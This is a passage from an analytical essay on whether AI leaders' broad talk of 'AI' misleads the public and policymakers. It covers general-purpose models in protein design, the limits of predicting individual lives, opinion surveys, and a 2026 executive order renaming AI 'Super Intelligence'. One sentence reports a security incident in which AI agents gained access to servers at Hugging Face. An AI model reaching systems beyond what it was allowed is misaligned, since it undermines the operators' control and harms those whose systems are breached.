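This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor warn about, since a reader of the headline could credit a chatbot with work done by specialised models. But Anthropic disclosed the role of those models, for which Horsman praises it, and published the prompt and the experimental data. Horsman also thinks the coordination is a real innovation, because people without expertise in protein design can now direct these tools in ordinary language.

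OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports a more direct test of what a general-purpose model can do by itself. The models designed proteins through reasoning and code. For one target, the model proposed how its protein and the target might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids. In the first laboratory round, GPT-6.2 designed small binders for five targets, but specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

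Of the 322 designs sent to the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 26 of the 35 successes were for two of the five targets, and one target had only one.

| Designer | What other specialised models did | Designs that bound |
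|---|---|---|
| Claude, August 2026 | Generated and scored the candidates | 22–35% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Supplied sequences and chose candidates | 10.9% |

Claude's higher rate came with much more help from specialised models. The targets and budgets also differed. Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. The table therefore doesn't show which general-purpose model is better at biology.

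OpenAI's second round went better. The models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. Of 272 redesigned pieces of therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound. Redesigning a binder is easier than inventing one, because the model starts from a known structure. On a computer test of building a protein around a fixed part, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, according to 凤凰网.

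The limits OpenAI gives are just as informative. oaoage reports that its models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold performs. OpenAI also warns that memorised material may have influenced some of the computer tests. Binding is only one step towards a drug, and tests of stability, biological activity and safety come later.

These results add protein design to the jobs that one general-purpose model can do, which further weakens Bender's claim that the systems are all purpose-built. They do not show that general-purpose models have replaced specialised ones. OpenAI still offers a specialised life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, which it released from research preview in September 2026.

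Some of the new ability may also come from specialised data. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the beginning of little-studied bacterial proteins and tested whether they could predict the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein model in the comparison, and lost this ability when Tu shuffled the sequences. GPT-6.2 showed no sign of the ability. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its latest models on large numbers of protein sequences. If so, Claude learned some of its biology much as a specialised model would, and its skill with text does not fully explain what it can do in biology.

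The two kinds of system are technically connected, however. OpenAI built a protein model, GPT-4b micro, from a small version of GPT-4o, and found that larger models trained on more data improved predictably, much as language models do. General-purpose models can also improve specialised ones. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal general-purpose model made more than 30 specialised biology models about four times faster on average, in just under four weeks. In a 2024 footnote, Amodei had listed better tools like AlphaFold among the things a general AI system might help to build.

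In protein science, then, it is reasonable to treat progress in general and specialised systems as related. That conclusion does not extend to every product called AI, because much of predictive AI faces a different problem.

### Why predicting a person's life is harder

Narayanan and Kapoor are most critical of systems that forecast what will happen to a particular person. In one of their cases, software estimated that an 85-year-old Medicare patient would be ready to leave care after 17 days. On that day she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurance payments stopped anyway. They also write that the tools courts use to predict crime are only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

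The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested how well researchers could predict such outcomes with good data and open competition. The organisers had 12,942 variables on 4,242 American families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. They asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had faced eviction. The teams could study the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes they had held back.

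The score was R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well. The teams used many methods, but they tended to make their largest errors on the same families.

These results are now old, and newer methods might do better. About 4,000 families is a small sample for 13,000 variables, so a model trained on data from millions of people might get more out of the same variables, though even a perfect algorithm couldn't use information missing from its data.

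Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with three defendants who have the same age, the same number of past offences and the same number of relatives with criminal records. One is deeply remorseful, the police arrested another by mistake, and the third intends to offend again. Suppose only the third reoffends. If the software is given only what the three have in common, the best it can do is assign each a risk of one in three. The average squared error is then (1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9) / 3, or about 0.22. A network a million times larger would do no better with the same inputs.

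AlphaFold had a great advantage here because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so a better algorithm can predict the shape more accurately from the sequence. A defendant's file contains much less of the information a court needs for a prediction, partly because some of what matters, such as a job offer or an illness next year, hasn't happened yet.

People also change their behaviour in response to predictions, while proteins do not change their shape. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a proposal to give donated kidneys first to the patients whom software expected to live longest after a transplant. Younger patients would have had priority, so people with kidney disease would have had less reason to protect their kidneys, since early failure would improve their chances of a transplant. Patients and doctors helped develop the system, and the participants dropped the plan after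 recognising the problem. The New Republic's reviewer adds that predictive systems often learn from one population and then make decisions about another.

A more capable general-purpose model might help with these problems by collecting better information. For example, a chatbot could interview loan applicants about circumstances that don't appear on a form. But applicants would have good reason to give whatever answers improved their chances, and no interview could reveal an illness that nobody expects.

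Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect predictive AI to improve much, because they think many of its flaws are inherent. That is convincing for decisions where one mistake can ruin someone's life, since modest accuracy is a poor reason to keep a particular person in jail. But it is too sweeping as a judgement on all prediction. If a bank makes 10,000 loans and a better score lowers the default rate from 5% to 4%, the bank avoids 100 defaults, even though it still can't say which borrowers will default.

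The leaders could accept much of this criticism, since Amodei counts missing data and chaotic systems among the limits on what intelligence can achieve.

### How the leaders can reply

Their simplest reply is that they are talking about general-purpose AI, not loan scoring. Amodei's definition of powerful AI describes a general-purpose model, and Hassabis's comparison with the Industrial Revolution is about AGI. AI's bad record in predicting crime is no evidence against either forecast, so Narayanan and Kapoor's charge fails as an objection to them.

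The reply works less well when a leader uses a different kind of system to make his point, as Altman did when he used social media feeds to illustrate the problem of aligning superintelligence. A feed that keeps people scrolling against their own long-term interests is a good example of a company pursuing the wrong goal, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people could control a system far more capable than themselves.

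The leaders can also point out that they often make the necessary distinctions. Hassabis calls AlphaFold a specialised system and Amodei calls it narrow, so critics would be wrong to accuse either man of not knowing the difference. But a qualification in a long essay does little to help someone who has heard only that AI will cure most diseases and must decide whether to trust a hospital's software for predicting when patients can go home.

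Bender's argument about marketing holds in a weaker form, because a broad word can help companies sell products even if nobody chose it to mislead. But she needs to allow for models that really do many different jobs. When OpenAI presents GPT-6 as both a programmer and a protein designer, it is describing two abilities of the same family of models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later work also shows that general talk about AI can be useful. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades as people and institutions adapt. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that will escape human control. Like Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, they write about AI in the singular. They disagree with the three leaders mainly about how quickly AI will change the world and how much control people will keep.

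This is consistent with their vehicle analogy. Someone can say truthfully that all vehicles need energy to move without assuming that a bicycle will soon reach orbit. Likewise, hospitals and banks may be slow to reorganise their work around any new software, whether it writes text or scores applicants, so a claim about slow adoption can reasonably cover both. But a general-purpose model's breakthrough in mathematics gives a bank no comparable reason to trust its loan-scoring software more.

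## Effects on public expectations and policy

If people confuse one kind of AI with another, they may buy the wrong software or write the wrong laws. To blame Altman, Amodei and Hassabis for such mistakes, a critic has to show a chain of four steps:

1. A leader makes a forecast about "AI".
2. The press repeats it, often without the qualifications.
3. People form expectations of AI in general, including systems the leader did not mean.
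4. Officials write policy for AI in general.

The leaders' essays and interviews show that they make these forecasts. There is some evidence that the press repeats them, since The Decoder put Hassabis's comparison of AI to ten industrial revolutions in a headline. But a headline doesn't show how many people read a forecast, remember it or believe it. Researchers would have to compare a large sample of articles with the original statements to find out whether reporters usually drop the qualifications.

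### Anthropic's survey of expectations

The most detailed evidence on the third step comes from Anthropic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares what US adults and Anthropic's staff expect from AI. 박정환's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel between 11 and 23 August 2026 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled 1,334 staff from all its departments in the same month.

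The researchers listed eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would actually use it. Half of the public sample answered for 2027 and half for 2030, while all the staff answered for 2030. The two groups largely agreed on what AI can do now, but expected very different things by 2030:

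| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI can do at least 80% of the respondent's current work | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of the respondent's working time that AI could cover | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| US economic growth implied by the median respondent's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers into an economic model. The public percentages exclude people who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of the sample, depending on the question. The 39% is therefore about 31% to 34% of everyone asked.

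These results suggest that the public does not simply absorb the leaders' forecasts. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI able to outperform Nobel Prize winners across most fields could be one to two years away, but most of the adults who gave an answer did not expect AI to be capable of even one Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

The leaders may still have influence despite the gap. Without their forecasts, the public figure might have been 20% instead of 39%. Anthropic's staff probably hear Amodei's views more often than anyone else, so their high expectations could be a sign of his influence. But many may have believed in rapid progress before they chose to work there.

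Sacher and colleagues instead favour the explanation that staff have more experience of what AI can do. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults. The two groups seem to reason about jobs in much the same way. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

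When Morning Consult put the same questions to 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%. Leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown that month, so a critic might have predicted the rise. But Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, describes two other events behind that month's alarm: a security incident in which AI agents gained access to servers at the company Hugging Face, and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Two surveys can't show which of these changed people's minds, if any did.

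### Hopes, fears and films

The leaders' optimism has not made the public optimistic. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Of those polled, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that more adults expected AI to affect society negatively than positively. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey of over 7,300 adults in which overall sentiment scored 42 out of 100. Respondents expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs.

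The leaders' warnings fit public opinion better than their promises do. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which Altman and Amodei also want. But people have reasons to worry besides the leaders' warnings. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver, Ron Theusch, who brought up *Terminator*, a film released four decades before Altman's essay, in 1984, and said that people relate to it.

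Some of the public's hopes for AI also match what the three leaders promise. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, and 48% put curing diseases such as cancer, which all three leaders promise, among their top three hopes for AI. But hoping for cures doesn't mean expecting them, and people would probably want a cure for cancer from any new technology. In the same survey, 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to AI.

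### Whether people tell systems apart

Most of these polls ask about "AI" without specifying a system, so they are a poor test of whether people confuse different kinds of AI. Theusch also imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. Another person in the Associated Press story, a teacher in Utah, uses AI to prepare assignments and worries about its effects on children. If both say AI is advancing "too fast", a pollster adds together an opinion about trucks and one about school software. The confusion may then come from the question, even if each person knows which system they mean.

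People give different answers when pollsters ask about separate uses of AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults. Of the tasks listed, people were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding on health insurance claims. Overall, 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that many Americans recognise that AI can recommend films and translate correctly.

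So the public doesn't see AI as equally good, or equally welcome, in every use. That weakens the third step but doesn't refute it. Someone may object to AI deciding insurance claims because a wrong refusal could leave a patient without care, and still overestimate how accurate the software is. Researchers could test this better by asking people how well AI predicts reoffending, telling half of them about a chatbot's success in mathematics, and then asking everyone again. If only that half raised their estimates, the critics would have direct evidence for their claim.

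### Experiments on the word "AI"

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the name of a decision-making system changes what people think of it. In the first of two experiments, 397 people, mostly from the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model". They rated how complex, controllable, familiar, humanlike and capable the system seemed. They also judged whether it would be worse or better than a person at 13 tasks, including predicting the weather, reading X-rays and predicting which criminals would reoffend.

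In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a factory worker called Chris. In one version, a system assigned Chris a machine part to check, and in another it evaluated his work. The researchers changed only the name of the decision-maker, using six terms for the system and "a manager" for comparison. Participants then rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted it.

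Langer and colleagues found that terminology affected how people perceived and evaluated the systems, including how much they trusted them. Because each person saw a randomly assigned term, this is good evidence that a label can matter by itself. The researchers also warned that people could choose terms strategically to influence others.

However, the groups were small, with 397 people divided among ten terms, or about 40 per term. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two terms is about 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/40), or 0.44 points. The experiment could therefore easily miss a modest difference between two terms, such as "AI" and "algorithm", even though it could detect that terms matter overall.

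The participants also had little information except the term. A patient whose insurer has just refused a claim knows much more about what the software does, so the name may matter less to them. Both experiments predate ChatGPT, so "AI" may bring different things to mind now.

These experiments varied a system's name but not the speaker, and they didn't add a forecast, so they don't isolate the effect of anything Altman, Amodei or Hassabis said. The polls don't isolate it either. Researchers could test for that effect by giving some people a passage from Altman's essay and others a version that names each kind of system, then asking both groups whether they would trust a bank's loan-scoring software.

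### From "Intelligence Age" to "Super Intelligence"

For the fourth step, the history of two phrases gives some evidence of how the language of AI reaches policy. Altman titled a September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age". OpenAI published a policy paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026 and launched a blog called *Intelligence Age* that August. The blog is now a regular section of the company's newsroom, next to sections on research and safety, and offers "perspectives on the intelligence age and the next economy".

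The blog's history complicates the impression of a deliberate campaign. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) explains that the blog had a different name at first, which Ball's team changed to avoid confusion with a non-profit, the AI Futures Project. Its posts give their authors' views, not OpenAI's. Ball also describes the present as "in the foothills of the singularity", the expression Hassabis had used at Stanford. So the leaders' language does spread among people who work on policy, at least inside the industry.

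The US government went further by prescribing a different phrase. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". An executive order of 29 September then directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order did not change the legal definition of AI.

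The new name, "Super Intelligence", therefore has a much wider meaning than the technical term "superintelligence". A 2020 US law defines AI as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Under a definition that broad, the name also covers an agency's software for spotting suspicious benefit claims.

It would be unfair to blame the three leaders for this. Amodei dislikes the term AGI, and OpenAI's proposal for limits uses "superintelligence" in its technical sense. Some of the influence may run from politicians to executives. *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*, in Tom's Guide, cites a CNBC report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX switched to the new word on their earnings calls that autumn, after the order. But Zuckerberg had already named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs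 in 2025, so he did not need to take the word from Trump.

The government also ignored the leaders on a more important matter, the pace of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump pushed back against calls for a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. Amodei has a similar fear about authoritarian states but still wants developers to pace their work.

### Broad terms in law

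A broad term has advantages in law. Developers change their methods every few years, and a law written only for today's LLMs could soon be out of date. Some rights should also apply whatever the method. For example, a person who loses a benefit through an automated decision needs an explanation and a way to appeal, whether the decision came from a neural network or a simple formula.

Ball's launch post suggests another reason, although he does not write about terminology. He argues that rulers have always depended on large numbers of soldiers and police to enforce their orders and taxpayers to fund the state. Autonomous systems could replace the soldiers, software could run much of the bureaucracy, and wealth from data centres could replace taxes on labour. Each change might look manageable alone, but together they could leave a government with little reason to care what its citizens want.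 A lawmaker who considered each kind of system separately could miss that danger.

Sinha argues that the language of AI misleads people about computer systems and derails policy. He borrows the term "suitcase word" from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who applied it to "intelligence" because people pack many unrelated mental processes, such as perception and planning, into that word. Sinha compares AI to what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, in which things share overlapping similarities but no single essential feature. The legal scholar Daniel Solove treated privacy the same way, as a cluster of different protections.

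The comparison with privacy also shows that a broad word need not produce bad law. Lawmakers can protect medical records and private homes with different rules and call both privacy. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines AI broadly but sets separate duties for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and for general-purpose models.

Sinha's criticism is strongest where officials rely on a label instead of information about a particular system. Suppose an agency receives a million benefit claims, 1% of them fraudulent. Its software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. That is 9,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged claims are honest. Calling the software "Super Intelligence" wouldn't change these numbers, but it could make an official less likely to check them. Langer and colleagues did not test this term or study officials,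 but their results make that worry reasonable.

### The commercial motive

Some critics think companies speak of AI so broadly because it helps them sell. Bender calls the practice marketing, and Sinha finds a similar motive behind the Dartmouth funding proposal. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who co-wrote the proposal, chose the name "artificial intelligence" largely to set the project apart from cybernetics, a rival approach led by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

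McCarthy's reasons are weak evidence about Altman's, but there is more recent evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic sell general-purpose models, so they benefit if customers believe that one product can do many jobs. Executives address investors on earnings calls, so a switch to "superintelligence" there looks at least partly commercial. Hassabis suggested that some of his peers' messaging might have to do with raising money.

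The companies give other reasons. Ball's team says it wants to preserve individual rights and agency as AI advances. Pachocki gave shared safety standards as his reason for publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he had mostly avoided talking about AI's benefits, partly because heads of AI companies who do so can sound like propagandists.

Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of its motives than the reasons it states. Anthropic's delay in training its next model is hard to explain as a sales tactic. A critic could reply that warnings about a product's power also advertise it, and that rich companies may find strict rules for advanced models easier to meet than new competitors would. Both replies are plausible, but they make the accusation of marketing hard to test, because both promises and warnings would count as evidence for it.

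If the leaders meant to sell AI to the American public, the polls suggest they have done it badly. They may have had more success with investors and large companies, which these polls did not cover separately. A commercial motive is therefore believable as one reason among several for how they speak, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main one. Such a motive also has no bearing on whether a forecast is true, since a company can profit from accurate and false predictions alike.
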